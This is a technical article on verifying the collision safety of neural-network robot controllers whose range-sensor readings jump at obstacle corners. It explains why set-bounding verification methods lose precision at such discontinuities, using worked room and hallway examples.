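# Verifying the safety of learned controllers when sensor readings are discontinuous

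## The controller, the range sensor and what a safety proof must show

Many mobile robots use a neural network to turn distance measurements into steering or motor commands. A training program adjusts the thousands of numerical weights in this learned controller until the robot does well in simulation, but nobody can tell from the weights what the robot will do in a position it never met in training. Formal verification starts with a mathematical model of the robot, its sensor and its controller, and a set of starting positions. It then tries to prove that no run from any of those positions ever reaches an unsafe state, such as a collision.

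Testing alone cannot prove safety, because the dangerous runs may be rare. In *Reachability Analysis for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Chen and Sankaranarayanan simulated a small system with four modes 5,000 times from random starting points, and one of the modes occurred in only six runs. They also mention more realistic systems in which nearly 100 million random simulations missed a safety violation that a more exhaustive search found quite easily.

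### One step of the closed loop

Robot, sensor and controller form a closed loop. The robot's position determines what the sensor measures, the measurement determines the command, and the command determines where the robot goes next. One step of the loop is

x′ = f(x, π(h(x)))

which reads from the inside out. The state x is the list of numbers that fixes the robot's situation at one moment. The sensor map h turns the state into a scan, the list of distances that the sensor would report there. The neural network π turns the scan into a command. The dynamics f, a model of the robot's physics, take the present state and the command and give the next state, x′.

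Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Case Study*, studied a small racing car that must turn the corners of a square of hallways. Its state consists of two position coordinates, the speed and the heading. For f they used the "bicycle model", a standard set of equations for vehicles with front steering. They fixed the throttle, so the only command is a steering angle between −15 and 15 degrees. Sun, Khedr and Shoukry (2018), in *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems*, used simpler physics for a robot moving among obstacles in a plane. Their f is linear, x′ = Ax + Bu, where u is the command and A and B are fixed tables of numbers.

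Much of the verification literature leaves h out. In the tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) write the loop as x′ = f(x, π(x)), which assumes that the controller knows the state exactly. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) treat this as the special case in which the sensor reports the state itself. In their general version, h has a second input for whatever else affects the measurement, such as lighting and weather for a camera. For a range sensor in a known, unchanging building, the positions of the walls are constants inside h.

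### How a range sensor forms a scan

A range sensor such as a LiDAR sends out laser rays at fixed angles and reports the distance to the first surface each ray meets. Sun and colleagues write the reading of ray i as the minimum distance to any obstacle point in that ray's direction. The car's sensor has 1,081 rays, spaced a quarter of a degree apart and covering 135 degrees to either side of the heading. If a ray meets nothing within range, the model of Ivanov and colleagues returns the maximum range, which they set at 5 metres because their unit was unreliable beyond that.

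When the surface is a flat wall the reading follows from trigonometry. A wall at perpendicular distance d gives the reading d/cos(a) along a ray that leaves at angle a from the perpendicular. With the wall 1 metre away, turning the robot so that a goes from 0 to 1 degree changes the reading by less than a fifth of a millimetre. Going from 75 to 76 degrees changes it by 27 centimetres. Rays almost parallel to a wall therefore turn a little uncertainty about heading into a lot of uncertainty about distance, even while they stay on the same wall. (When a ray slips past the edge of an obstacle, the reading can also jump.)

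Real scans are slightly more complicated than those h describes. Programs using the Robot Operating System (ROS), a common robotics software framework, exchange scans in a standard message called *LaserScan*. It records the first and last angle, the angular step, the minimum and maximum range, and the list of distances in metres. It also has a field for the time between rays, because a moving robot measures them from different places. Most models in this literature ignore that delay and treat the scan as instantaneous.

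### The network, and what happens between samples

A feed-forward network computes its command in layers. Each layer takes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies a fixed function to each sum z. In a ReLU ("rectified linear unit") network that function is max(0, z), so the command is a continuous, piecewise linear function of the scan. In a tanh network it is the hyperbolic tangent, a smooth S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. The function affects which verification tools can be used. Sun and colleagues rely on the linear pieces of ReLU networks, while Ivanov and colleagues trained tanh networks because the tool they used, Verisig, accepts only smooth functions. Huang, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *ReachNN*, approximate the network by polynomials with a bound on the error, and can handle either kind.

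At regular instants, the controller takes a scan and computes a command, which the motors hold until the next instant. Engineers call this sampled control. Huang and colleagues describe the robot's motion with a differential equation in which the command stays constant for one control period, so f in the closed-loop equation stands for the result of a whole period of motion. The racing car samples ten times a second and reaches about 2.4 metres per second, so it travels up to about 24 centimetres between scans. Ivanov and colleagues wanted to prove that the car never comes within 30 centimetres of a wall. Because the car can travel most of that distance between scans, the proof must cover the motion between sampling instants as well as the instants themselves.

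### Why checking the network alone does not show that the robot is safe

Tools that verify a neural network alone are faster and more mature than tools that verify the full control loop. They take a set of inputs and prove a statement about the network's outputs. That statement covers only one execution of the network, but collisions result from many executions in a row, with the physical system moving between them.

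The best-known case is ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft when to turn to avoid a collision. An early prototype replaced its very large rule table with 45 small ReLU networks, which became a standard test for network verifiers. One typical property is that the network commands a turn when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. This doesn't guarantee safety, because the command may come too late or the next command may undo it. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) analysed the closed loop instead and found collisions even under favourable assumptions: perfect sensors, an aircraft that obeys every command instantly, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed.

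Their analysis checks for collisions only once a second, when the system issues its advice. They define a collision as a separation under 500 feet, but two aircraft flying head-on at the top speeds they allow together cover 2,400 feet in a second, so the pair could come within 500 feet of each other and separate again between checks. The collisions they found remain valid, but proving safety this way would require extending the analysis to continuous time, which they say is possible.

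A simpler example is a robot that rolls straight towards a wall. Its state x is its distance from the wall in metres, and its sensor has one forward ray, so h(x) = x. The network is a single ReLU unit, π(r) = max(0, r/2), and its output u is how far the robot is commanded to advance in the next period. A network verifier can prove that u never exceeds half the measured distance r. On a dry floor the next state is x − u, and the robot never touches the wall. On a slippery floor where the robot slides a further 0.6 metres each period, the same network still has the proven property, but a robot that starts 1 metre away hits the wall in the first step.

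Checking the network over a whole box of possible scans can also produce failures that don't show the robot is unsafe, because the box includes combinations of distances that no position in the building could produce. Only the sensor model, h, can rule these out. Handling h also takes much of the verification time. In the racing-car study, the network took roughly 10% of that time, and most of the rest went on the car's motion and, especially, the sensor model.

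### Reachable sets and over-approximation

The reachable set at a given time contains every state that the closed loop can be in at that time if it starts anywhere in a given set R₀. R₁ is the set of all next states from R₀, and so on. The robot is safe if none of these sets contains an unsafe state and the robot cannot pass through one between steps.

Computing reachable sets exactly is impossible in general. Chen and Sankaranarayanan recall a proof that the problem is undecidable (no algorithm can answer it in every case) even for systems that only switch between constant velocities, if they have three or more state variables. Verifiers therefore compute an over-approximation, a set that contains the true reachable set and may contain more. They usually choose a kind of set that is easy to store, such as a box. Boxes are convex, meaning that the straight segment between any two points in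 a box lies in the box. The union of two separate boxes is not convex, and its convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains it, also includes the space between the boxes.

An over-approximation can be too loose to prove that a safe robot is safe. Suppose the robot on the dry floor starts between 1 and 2 metres from the wall, and coming closer than 0.2 metres counts as unsafe. Since x′ = x/2, the true reachable set after one step is the interval from 0.5 to 1, which is safe. A crude verifier first bounds the command between 0.5 and 1, then subtracts any such command from any starting distance, which gives an interval from 1 − 1 = 0 to 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. This interval contains the true set, as an over-approximation must, but it also overlaps the unsafe zone, so the verifier cannot prove safety. The overlap arises because the verifier pairs the command for a robot 2 metres from the wall with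 the position of a robot 1 metre from it.

If the unsafe zone is instead everything closer than 0.6 metres, the same interval overlaps it again, but this time the danger is real, because a robot that starts at 1 metre ends at 0.5. The verifier's output is the same in both cases, so proving danger requires an actual run, which here we can compute from the equations with a starting distance of 1 metre. If an over-approximation misses the unsafe zone entirely, that proves the system safe, because the true set lies inside the over-approximation.

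Two remedies are common. One is to split the starting set. With 1 to 1.5 and 1.5 to 2 metres handled separately, the crude method gives 0.25 to 1 and 0.5 to 1.25, and both stay outside the 0.2-metre zone. The other is to carry forward the relation between distance and command (u = x/2) rather than only a range of commands, which gives the exact answer here. Huang and colleagues argue for this because plain intervals lose the dependencies between variables. Without either remedy, the error grows with each step. A second step from the interval 0 to 1.5 gives −0.75 to 1.5, which includes positions inside the wall, while the true set has shrunk to between 0.25 and 0.5.

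A verification method is sound if it never declares a system safe when its model of that system is unsafe. Soundness permits any number of false alarms, so a sound verifier needs a third answer besides yes and no. The verifier that Li and colleagues describe returns "verified", "falsified" or "unknown". Nearly all "unknown" cases may be safe, as happened in a benchmark for camera-based automatic emergency braking that divides the starting states into 10,000 patches. An earlier method proved 2,669 patches safe, found crashes in 3,463 and left 3,868 undecided. Akinwande and colleagues later decided all the remaining patches, finding that 3,867 were safe and one contained a crash. These proofs concern a generative model that stands in for the camera, so they apply to a real car only as far as that model is faithful.

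### Two families of method

One family of methods steps a set that bounds the possible states forward in time. For a controller that knows the state, Huang and colleagues first bound the commands that the network can give over the current set. They then propagate the set through the differential equation under every such command and use the set at the end of the period as the next starting point. The sets computed along the way cover the motion between samples. With a range sensor, the method must first bound the scans that the current set can produce. According to Chen and Sankaranarayanan, such methods can handle more than a billion variables when the dynamics are linear but only tens when they are nonlinear, and they mostly give guarantees for a limited time. The racing-car proofs, for example, cover seven seconds of driving.

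The other family replaces the robot with an abstraction, a simpler and often finite model that allows every behaviour of the original and perhaps others. Sun and colleagues divide the states into finitely many regions and begin by allowing a move from every region to every other. A solver then removes each move that it can prove impossible under the closed-loop equation. Any move it fails to remove may cause a false alarm but cannot cause the method to miss a collision. The method then searches backwards. It marks the regions that touch an obstacle as unsafe, then marks every region with a move into a marked one, and repeats this until nothing changes. The unmarked regions are safe for all time, so the result is a map of safe starting positions instead of a verdict on one starting set. The drawback is the number of regions. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods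 in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, say that discrete abstractions are prone to combinatorial explosion and have therefore attracted less attention than more scalable methods.

Bounding sets are usually paired with forward search and finite models with backward search, but they don't have to be. Bak and Tran also work backwards from collisions, but they carry exact sets of aircraft states through the dynamics and make only the network's input finite, by rounding the state before passing it to the network. In the braking benchmark, Akinwande and colleagues needed a backward computation from the crash states, joined to a forward one partway through the run, for over half of the patches they proved safe.

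## Where a range reading jumps, and the shape of the regions between jumps

### One room, one obstacle, one ray

A point robot is in a square room 10 metres on each side. Its position (p1, p2) is p1 metres east and p2 metres north of the room's south-west corner. A square obstacle covers the area from 4 to 6 metres in both directions. The robot never turns, and its sensor has a single ray, which points east.

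In the strip west of the obstacle, where p1 is less than 4 and p2 is between 4 and 6, the ray hits the obstacle and the reading is 4 − p1. Everywhere else the ray reaches the east wall and the reading is 10 − p1. The reading is 3 metres at (1, 5.99) and 9 metres at (1, 6.01), two centimetres further north. The jump is 6 metres wherever the robot crosses the edge of the strip, because that is the distance from the obstacle's west face to the east wall.

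The jump set consists of two segments, one from (4, 4) to (0, 4) and one from (4, 6) to (0, 6). Each starts at a corner of the obstacle and runs opposite to the ray's direction until it meets a wall. Sun and colleagues use such lines to divide the workspace. If the robot is exactly on one of these segments, the ray touches the corner. A reading is a minimum distance, so it takes the shorter value there, and the segment belongs to the strip. A proof that covered only the interiors of the two regions would omit these positions.

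The cell from which the ray hits the obstacle is a rectangle, 4 metres by 2. The cell from which it hits the east wall is the other 88 square metres of free floor, shaped like a C that opens to the west. This second cell is not convex, and its convex hull is the whole room, including the obstacle and the rectangle. A verifier that stored the C as its hull would have to allow for a reading of 7 metres at (3, 5), where the true reading is 1 metre.

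The remedy is to cut the C into convex pieces. Extending the obstacle's north and south faces eastwards to the wall gives two strips, each 10 metres by 4, and a 4-by-2 rectangle between them. Any such cut needs at least three pieces. The points (1, 3.9), (1, 6.1) and (6.1, 5) all lie in the C, but the straight segment between any two of them leaves it, so no convex piece can contain more than one.

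Ugav, LaValle and Halperin (2022), in *Localization with Single or Antipodal Distance Measurements*, use the same kind of cut to work out where a robot could be from one or two distance measurements. They draw a line through every corner, parallel to the ray, and stop it where it meets a wall. These lines divide the free space into trapezoids and triangles, which are always convex, and from anywhere in one of them, the ray hits the same wall. For the eastward ray in this room, the method gives the four rectangles above. The reading jumps across some of the lines, but others are artificial boundaries with the same formula on both sides.

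Extra rays often make the artificial cuts unnecessary. With four rays pointing north, east, south and west, the jump lines alone divide the free floor into eight rectangles around the obstacle. In the four corner rectangles, every ray reaches an outer wall, so the same formulas hold in all four, although these rectangles don't touch each other.

### Jumps and kinks

Not every corner causes a jump. If the ray instead points north-east from (3, 1), it just touches the obstacle's south-east corner, 4.2 metres away. If the robot then moves slightly south-east, the ray misses the corner and continues to the east wall, 9.9 metres away. The north-west corner causes a jump in the same way.

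The south-west corner does not cause a jump. From (1, 1) the ray points at this corner, and a small move to either side makes it land on the west face or the south face, about 4.2 metres away in both cases. The reading there is √2 times the larger of 4 − p1 and 4 − p2. The two formulas agree on the diagonal p1 = p2, so the reading is continuous and has only a kink, where its slope changes. The north-east corner has no effect, since the line backwards from it runs through the obstacle. A corner therefore causes a jump when the ray can pass it into free space, which requires one of its two faces to point towards the robot and the other to point away.

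Kinks also occur where two walls of the room meet. Beyond the obstacle, the north-east ray's reading is √2 times the smaller of 10 − p1 and 10 − p2, and the ray switches from the east wall to the north wall on the same diagonal. ReLU networks have similar kinks, and a method that handles those can usually handle the sensor's kinks in the same way. It cannot handle jumps that way, because taking the larger or smaller of continuous formulas, however many times, always gives a continuous result.

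A limit on the sensor's range adds another kink. With the 5-metre limit that Ivanov and colleagues used for their racing car, the eastward reading stays at 5 metres while the east wall is farther away than that, and begins to fall once the robot passes p1 = 5.

The limit also shrinks the jumps. Along the edge of the strip, the longer reading is now 5 metres instead of 10 − p1, while the shorter one is still 4 − p1, so the jump is 1 + p1. This is only 1 metre at the west wall but almost 5 metres beside the obstacle. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) describes an indoor robot whose software caps all readings at 3 metres, to match the range used in training and verification, although its sensor reaches 12. In the example room, a 3-metre limit removes the jump where p1 is less than 1, because both readings are then 3 metres. Closer to the obstacle, the jump is p1 − 1. A limit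 can never enlarge a jump, but it helps least close to the obstacle, where a wrong command is most dangerous.

All this assumes that a surface out of range produces the maximum reading. *Filtering and Planning in Information Spaces* (LaValle, 2009) instead defines a depth-limited sensor that gives the symbol # when the distance lies outside its working range. A neural network takes numbers as input, so the software must replace the symbol with a number. Using the maximum range gives a kink, but using zero would add a jump, because the reading would fall from 5 metres to 0 as the wall went out of range.

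### Steep but continuous change

The reading of a ray almost parallel to a wall can also change by several metres without a jump. If the wall is 1 metre away, the reading is 5.8 metres at 80 degrees from the perpendicular and 11.5 metres at 85 degrees. The difference of 5.7 metres is almost as large as the jump in the example room, but the ray stays on one wall, so the reading passes through every value in between.

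Splitting a region into smaller ones reduces the spread of readings when the reading changes continuously, but not necessarily when it jumps. If a verifier splits the interval from 80 to 85 degrees in half, the readings spread over 1.9 metres in one half and 3.8 in the other, and further splitting makes the spread as small as needed. If a region contains positions on both sides of a 6-metre jump, the spread stays at about 6 metres or more however small the region is, so splitting helps only if the cut follows the jump set.

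For a wall at perpendicular distance d, a reading r changes by r² sin(a)/d metres per radian of turn, where a is the beam's angle from the perpendicular. This rate has no upper bound unless the sensor has a range limit. If the limit is M metres, the rate cannot exceed M²/d. For a 5-metre limit and a wall 1 metre away, the bound is 25 metres per radian, or about 44 centimetres per degree. At 30 centimetres from the wall, the margin that Ivanov and colleagues wanted their car to keep, it is about 1.5 metres per degree. A small heading error can therefore change the reading more when the robot is closer to the wall.

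As the robot moves, a jump in the range reading can become a steep but continuous change. Suppose a car drives north along the middle of a 1.5-metre-wide hallway that turns right into a long hallway of the same width. One metre before the inner corner of the turn, a ray that just touches the corner reads 1.25 metres, while a ray that just misses it reaches the far wall of the next hallway and reads 3.1 metres. The jump grows as the car approaches the corner. When the car is almost level with it, the reading jumps from about 0.75 metres to the 5-metre limit.

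Once the car has passed that level, the rays that slipped past the corner land on its other face, so the readings no longer jump. The sensor model of Ivanov and colleagues has four cases inside the turn, one for each wall, and with the range limit all the switches between them are continuous. But when the car is 1 centimetre past the corner, the readings still climb from 0.75 to 5 metres within about two-thirds of a degree, which is the space of two or three rays on the racing car's sensor. Such a steep climb can be almost as hard for a verifier to handle as a true jump, until it splits the set very finely.

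Practitioners do not always distinguish jumps in a scan from steep but continuous changes. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) covers a similar car and notes that small changes in its position can change the scan dramatically, which makes it hard for a network alone to infer the position. That description fits both jumps and steep changes. The controller in that study also chooses distinctly different actions depending on the sign of an error term, so its command can jump even where the scan does not.

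### Jump sets for a robot that turns

So far the ray has kept a fixed direction, and each jump set has been a straight segment on the floor. If the robot can also turn, its state includes a heading θ, and moving, turning, or both can cause a jump.

If a robot at (1, 5) sweeps its ray around the room, the reading jumps between 3.2 and 9.5 metres at 18.4 degrees on either side of east, where the ray passes the obstacle's two western corners. LaValle calls such a jump a gap and describes a sensor that reports only the order in which gaps appear around the robot. The gaps in one scan and the jump lines on the floor belong to the same set of states, those where the reading jumps. The gaps appear when the ray turns and the robot stays still, and the lines appear when the robot moves with the ray's direction fixed.

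For the obstacle's north-west corner, at (4, 6), the ray passes through the corner when

(4 − p1) sin θ = (6 − p2) cos θ

and the corner lies ahead of the robot. Here θ is the ray's direction, measured anticlockwise from east. For any fixed θ this is the equation of a straight line in p1 and p2. When θ varies too, the equation describes a curved surface. Three positions one metre from the west wall show the curve:

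| Position | Direction at the jump | Reading at the corner | Reading just past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 6) | 0° | 3.0 m | 9.0 m |
| (1, 3) | 45° | 4.2 m | 9.9 m |
| (1, 0) | 63.4° | 6.7 m | 11.2 m |

Moving 3 metres south from the first position turns the jump direction by 45 degrees, but moving another 3 metres south turns it by only 18.4 degrees. On a flat surface, the two changes would be equal.

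We can picture the surface by stacking copies of the floor plan, one for each direction of the ray. Each copy has a straight jump line that starts at the corner and runs opposite to the ray's direction. The line turns a little from each copy to the next, so the lines form a spiral ramp around a vertical axis through the corner. Ugav and colleagues use this surface and cut it off where walls block the ray. If the sensor has several rays at fixed angles to the heading, each corner has one ramp per ray. The ramps have the same shape, and each is shifted in heading by its ray's offset angle.

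Boxes and other flat-sided sets cannot follow a spiral exactly. Suppose a verifier replaces the curve between the first two rows of the table with a straight line. Halfway along, at (1, 4.5), the line puts the jump at 22.5 degrees instead of the true 26.6, so the verifier would assign any ray between these two angles to the wrong surface. To remain sound, it must allow both readings throughout a band wide enough to contain the true curve. Halving the length of each straight piece cuts the error to about a quarter, so the band can be made as narrow as necessary, but a narrower band requires more pieces.

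Turning also complicates the formula inside each cell. The reading from a flat wall is a linear function of position plus a constant, such as 10 − p1, when the heading is fixed, but it involves division by a cosine when the heading varies. Sun and colleagues avoid both difficulties by assuming that the sensor's heading never changes, as on a four-rotor drone that keeps facing the same way. Ivanov and colleagues, whose car has to steer around corners, list this assumption as a limitation of the earlier work.

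### How many cells there are

Suppose each of k rays has one straight jump line, with a near reading on one side and a far reading on the other. Taken separately, the rays allow 2^k combinations of near and far, but most correspond to no position on the floor.

To see why, draw the lines one at a time. The j-th line crosses at most j − 1 earlier lines, and the crossings divide it into at most j pieces. Each piece splits one existing cell in two, so the line adds at most j cells. Starting from a single cell, k lines give at most

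1 + k + k(k − 1)/2

cells. For three lines the maximum is 7, against 8 combinations. For ten lines it is 56, against 1,024.

Real arrangements often have fewer cells than this. A single ray passing ten corners gives parallel lines, which cut an open floor into only 11 strips. Ten rays passing a single corner give lines that fan out from it and cut the floor around it into 10 sectors. But with rays a quarter of a degree apart, neighbouring lines in the fan are only 1.3 centimetres apart 3 metres from the corner, so about 15 of them can cross a region 20 centimetres wide.

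The region counts measured by Sun and colleagues fit the square law much better than the exponential growth in rays and corners that they describe. In a workspace with 12 corners, they counted 2,418 regions for 38 rays, 23,347 for 120 rays and 142,487 for 298 rays. Going from 120 to 298 rays multiplies the number of rays by 2.5 and the number of regions by 6.1, which is close to 2.5 squared. If each pair of ray and corner gave a line and all the lines crossed, the formula above would allow about 6.4 million regions for 298 rays. The actual count is about 2% of that, because many of the lines are parallel, stop at an obstacle or never enter the free space.

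The finite model of Sun and colleagues combines every floor region with every interval of the other state variables, such as speed. With ten intervals for each of two velocity components, 142,487 regions become about 14 million abstract states, with about 200 trillion ordered pairs of states between which a move might be possible. The combinatorial explosion that Manganaris and colleagues warn about therefore comes more from these extra variables than from the geometry of the rays. They also consider it unrealistic in most cases to assume that a discrete model can represent the environment faithfully.

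For a robot that turns, the cells are three-dimensional. Ten flat planes divide space into at most 176 cells. Spiral ramps can divide it into more, but the number still grows no faster than the cube of the number of surfaces. For a single turning ray, Ugav and colleagues prove a tighter bound, in which the number of cells is proportional to the number of pairs of corners with a clear line between them. The example room has 8 corners, counting those of the obstacle, and 20 of the 28 possible pairs have a clear line. The trapezoids rearrange whenever the ray lines up with one of these pairs, which happens twice in a full turn, and each rearrangement creates two or three new cells. The total is therefore roughly a hundred. (Their analysis excludes parallel walls, so one would first have to skew the room and the obstacle slightly.)

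Some of these cells are unnecessary for verification because the trapezoids depend on the wall behind the robot as well as the wall the ray hits. In a convex room with n walls and no obstacles, a ray can hit only n walls and its reading never jumps, yet the method produces a number of cells proportional to n².

A verifier that follows a small set of states has to handle only the few cells that the set overlaps. Ivanov and colleagues also describe the complexity as exponential in the number of rays, because each ray might hit different walls, but in their completed runs with 21 rays the verifier followed an average of only 1.15 to 2.83 separate paths through the sensor model, depending on the controller. With 41 rays the average was 2.19. They kept the sets small by cutting the car's 20-centimetre range of starting positions into slices 2 to 5 millimetres wide. In the 41-ray case, 2 of the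 100 slices had not finished after 24 hours, so the averages may understate how many paths the hardest slices involve.

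## Why bounding reachable sets fails at a jump

Splitting the starting set into smaller boxes tightens an over-approximation. The usual argument that enough splitting leads to a proof assumes that one step of the closed loop never increases the distance between two states by more than a factor of L. The next states from a box of width w then lie within Lw of each other. A crude bound on that spread may be several times too large, but it still shrinks in proportion to w. Over a fixed number of steps n, the error can grow by a factor of about Lⁿ, which may be huge but does not depend on w. If every run keeps some margin from the unsafe zone, small enough boxes bring the error below that margin and the proof succeeds.

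Splitting the starting set works in practice when the loop is continuous. ARCH-COMP, a yearly friendly competition between verification tools, has a benchmark in which a robot must avoid an obstacle and reach a goal within six seconds. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) states that the tool CORA could prove one of the benchmark's two controllers correct only by splitting the starting set recursively. Another tool, CROWN-Reach, divided the same set into 640 boxes and verified the controller on them in parallel.

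The argument relies on nearby states having nearby next states, and a jump in the sensor reading breaks that premise. In the 10-metre room with the square obstacle and one ray pointing east, the box of positions with p1 between 1 and 1.2 and p2 between 5.9 and 6.1 crosses the obstacle's north edge at p2 = 6. Readings in this box lie between 2.8 and 3 metres up to the edge, and between 8.8 and 9 metres north of it. The hull of these readings runs from 2.8 to 9 metres, so 5.8 of its 6.2 metres are readings that never occur in the box.

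For any box that crosses the edge, the hull of the readings stays at least 6 metres wide until a cut follows the edge exactly. Halving this box from north to south happens to make that cut, but the verifier must also assign the edge itself, where the reading is short, to the southern half. If the box had run from 5.9 to 6.12, repeated halving would never produce a cut at 6.

Splitting the starting set more finely reduces the number of starting positions affected. If a verifier cuts a 20-centimetre range into 100 slices, perhaps only one contains the edge, and the verifier may prove the other 99 safe. But a proof for the whole starting set must cover the remaining slice, and slices that start away from the edge can reach it later.

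### What each bounding method assumes

Interval arithmetic carries a lower and an upper bound through every operation of a program. When the program tests whether the ray hits the obstacle, a box of positions across the edge includes some where the ray hits and some where it misses, so the result must be the smallest interval containing both readings. The bounds are sound even where the reading is discontinuous, but they need continuity to tighten as the box shrinks. A kink does no harm because the reading is still continuous there.

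A Lipschitz bound is also sound only if the reading is continuous. It takes the reading at the centre of the box and allows it to change by at most L metres per metre of distance. In the example room, L = 1 is correct for the eastward reading within each cell, but not across the jump at the edge. The reading at the centre of the box, (1.1, 6), is 2.9 metres, and p1 differs from its central value by at most 0.1, so L = 1 gives a bound of 2.8 to 3 metres. The readings at all positions north of the edge fall outside this range.

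A larger L does not solve this, because the required L grows without limit as the two positions approach the edge from opposite sides. Positions 2 centimetres apart require L = 300, and positions 2 millimetres apart require 3,000. Any L estimated from sampled pairs of positions is finite, so it is too small across a jump. At a kink, by contrast, the steeper of the two slopes is a valid L.

Taylor models describe a function by a polynomial plus an interval that covers the error. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) uses them to enclose a robot's motion. The paper's tool inserts a rough path into the differential equation, integrates to get a better path, and repeats this until the polynomial has the required degree. It then picks a trial error interval and integrates once more with that interval included. If the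 resulting interval fits inside the trial interval, the enclosure is valid. If it doesn't, the tool enlarges the trial interval. A jump in the sensor reading does not affect this step, because the command stays constant for the whole control period and the motion during that period is smooth. The jump makes it hard to bound the command at the start of the period.

Suppose a verifier represents the eastward reading by a Taylor model across the edge at p1 = 1, where the reading is 3 metres on one side and 9 on the other. A polynomial is continuous, so it has one value at the edge, and the error interval must cover the difference between that value and both readings. The interval is therefore at least 6 metres wide, whatever the degree of the polynomial. At a kink, the error does shrink with the box, but halving the box cuts the error of a straight-line approximation to only a half, compared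 with about a quarter for a smooth function.

Modern network verifiers enclose each operation between two linear functions and combine these layer by layer. For a ReLU whose input lies between −w and w, Li and colleagues use the line (z + w)/2 as the upper bound and a line through the origin as the lower. The gap between the two lines at the kink is w/2, so it vanishes as the input box shrinks. Their verifier, α,β-CROWN, depends on this because it keeps splitting a box until the linear bounds are tight enough to decide whether the property holds.

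For the jump from 3 to 9 metres, any upper line must be at least 9 at the edge and any lower line at most 3, so the gap there is at least 6 metres for every w. Tilting the lines doesn't help, because two parallel lines that follow the rise are still 6 metres apart.

Li and colleagues' list of operators for α,β-CROWN includes maximum and minimum, which produce kinks, but no step function. A user could replace the jump with a steep ramp, but the proof would then apply to a different sensor. A ramp 1 millimetre wide would give readings between 3 and 9 metres within that millimetre, where the real sensor gives only 3 or 9. The verifier would also need boxes about a tenth of a millimetre wide to reduce the spread of readings to 0.6 metres.

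### A robot that hovers at the edge

A simple example of the effect on a reachable set is a robot that moves only north (up) and south (down) along the line p1 = 1. Its controller moves it at 1 metre per second, down when the reading exceeds 5 metres and up otherwise. The robot takes a scan every 0.1 seconds, so it moves 10 centimetres per step. Above height 6, the reading is 9 metres and the robot moves down. At height 6 or slightly below, the reading is 3 metres and the robot moves up.

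A robot that starts at 5.95 alternates between 5.95 and 6.05 forever. Every start between 5.95 and 6.05 alternates in the same way, and the robot always stays between 5.9 and 6.1. After an odd number of steps, the reachable set has two pieces, one from 5.9 to 5.95 and one from 6.05 to 6.1. After an even number of steps, it is the starting interval again.

A verifier that keeps one interval for the height and one for the reading finds that the reading is between 3 and 9 metres, so it must allow for any vertical speed from 1 metre per second downward to 1 metre per second upward. At each step, it therefore extends the height interval by 0.1 metres at both ends. After ten steps the interval runs from 4.95 to 7.05 metres, a width of 2.1 metres, although the true states fit within 0.2 metres. If heights above 6.5 metres were unsafe, the proof would fail at the fifth step.

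Suppose the verifier first cuts the starting interval into 100 slices of 1 millimetre. For 99 of them the bound is exact and stays 1 millimetre wide. The slice that contains both readings grows to 2.001 metres in ten steps, so a hundred times the work has reduced the worst width by less than 5%. Faster sampling doesn't help either. With a scan every 0.01 seconds the robot soon settles within a centimetre of the edge, but the bound still widens by 2 metres every second. (The bound does stay tight if the verifier follows the two readings as separate cases.)

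If the controller is reversed, so that the robot moves up on a long reading and down on a short one, the true reachable set after ten steps consists of the heights from 4.95 to 5 and from 7 to 7.05. The unsplit bound is still 4.95 to 7.05. Its endpoints are now exact, but it includes the heights between 5 and 7, which the robot cannot reach. A robot that passes a pillar on the left or the right depending on one reading has a reachable set with a similar gap, and the hull of that set includes the pillar.

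The in-between readings can also produce commands outside the range that real readings produce. A network trained only along this line would never receive a reading of 6 metres, and its output for that reading might be 3 metres per second upwards. The unsplit bound would have to allow for that speed and widen by 0.4 metres per step.

### The same robot in continuous time

If the controller reacted continuously, the robot's height would obey a differential equation with speed −1 above 6 and +1 at 6 or just below. This equation has no ordinary solution that starts at height 6. The robot can't rise from 6, because it must move down at any height above 6, and it can't stay at 6, because its speed there must be +1. Cortés (2009), in *Discontinuous Dynamical Systems*, discusses the same equation with the jump moved to zero. Carathéodory's weaker definition lets a solution violate the equation on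 a set of times of total length zero, such as isolated instants. Staying at 6 violates the equation at every instant, so no solution exists under that definition either.

If the speed at exactly 6 were 0 instead of +1, an ordinary solution would exist and the robot would stay there. Oddly, then, whether a solution exists depends on the speed at a single height. Aleksei Filippov's definition removes this dependence. It takes the closed convex hull of the speeds at all points within a small distance of the current state, ignoring any set of zero volume, and then lets the distance shrink to zero. Where the speed is continuous, only the ordinary value is left. At height 6, every speed from −1 to 1 is left, including 0, so a robot that starts at 6.05 moves down for 0.05 seconds and then stays at 6. Cortés gives mild conditions under which a Filippov solution exists from every starting state. The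 speed must be bounded near each point and meet a technical requirement.

Filippov's hull resembles the hull that a verifier forms, but it contains only speeds the robot really has near the jump, so it would exclude the speed of 3 metres per second at a reading of 6 metres. Filippov's definition makes the motion well defined but does not tighten an interval bound, because any small box around height 6 still contains speeds from −1 to 1.

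It also permits more than one solution from the same state. With the reversed controller, a robot at height 6 may go up, go down, or wait for any length of time before doing either, and a proof has to cover all of these.

A sampled controller avoids the question of whether a solution exists, because the command is constant between scans. But a result does not always carry over between sampled and continuous feedback. In the 2026 competition, three tools proved that a pendulum met its specification when its controller updated the command every 0.05 seconds. The fourth tool, immrax, supports only continuous feedback, under which the same network violated the specification.

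### Friction, contact and switching

The robot's physics can be discontinuous even if its sensor is not. Cortés describes a brick that slides down a ramp with angle θ and friction coefficient ν. Its acceleration is

g sin θ − ν g cos θ · sign(v)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, v is the speed, and sign(v) is 1 for downhill motion, −1 for uphill motion and 0 at rest. In reality, a brick with enough friction stops and stays put. In the equation it cannot, because at v = 0 the friction term vanishes and the brick should start to slide. Filippov's definition allows every acceleration between g(sin θ − ν cos θ) and g(sin θ + ν cos θ) at v = 0. This range includes zero if ν is at least tan θ, or about 0.36 on a 20-degree ramp.

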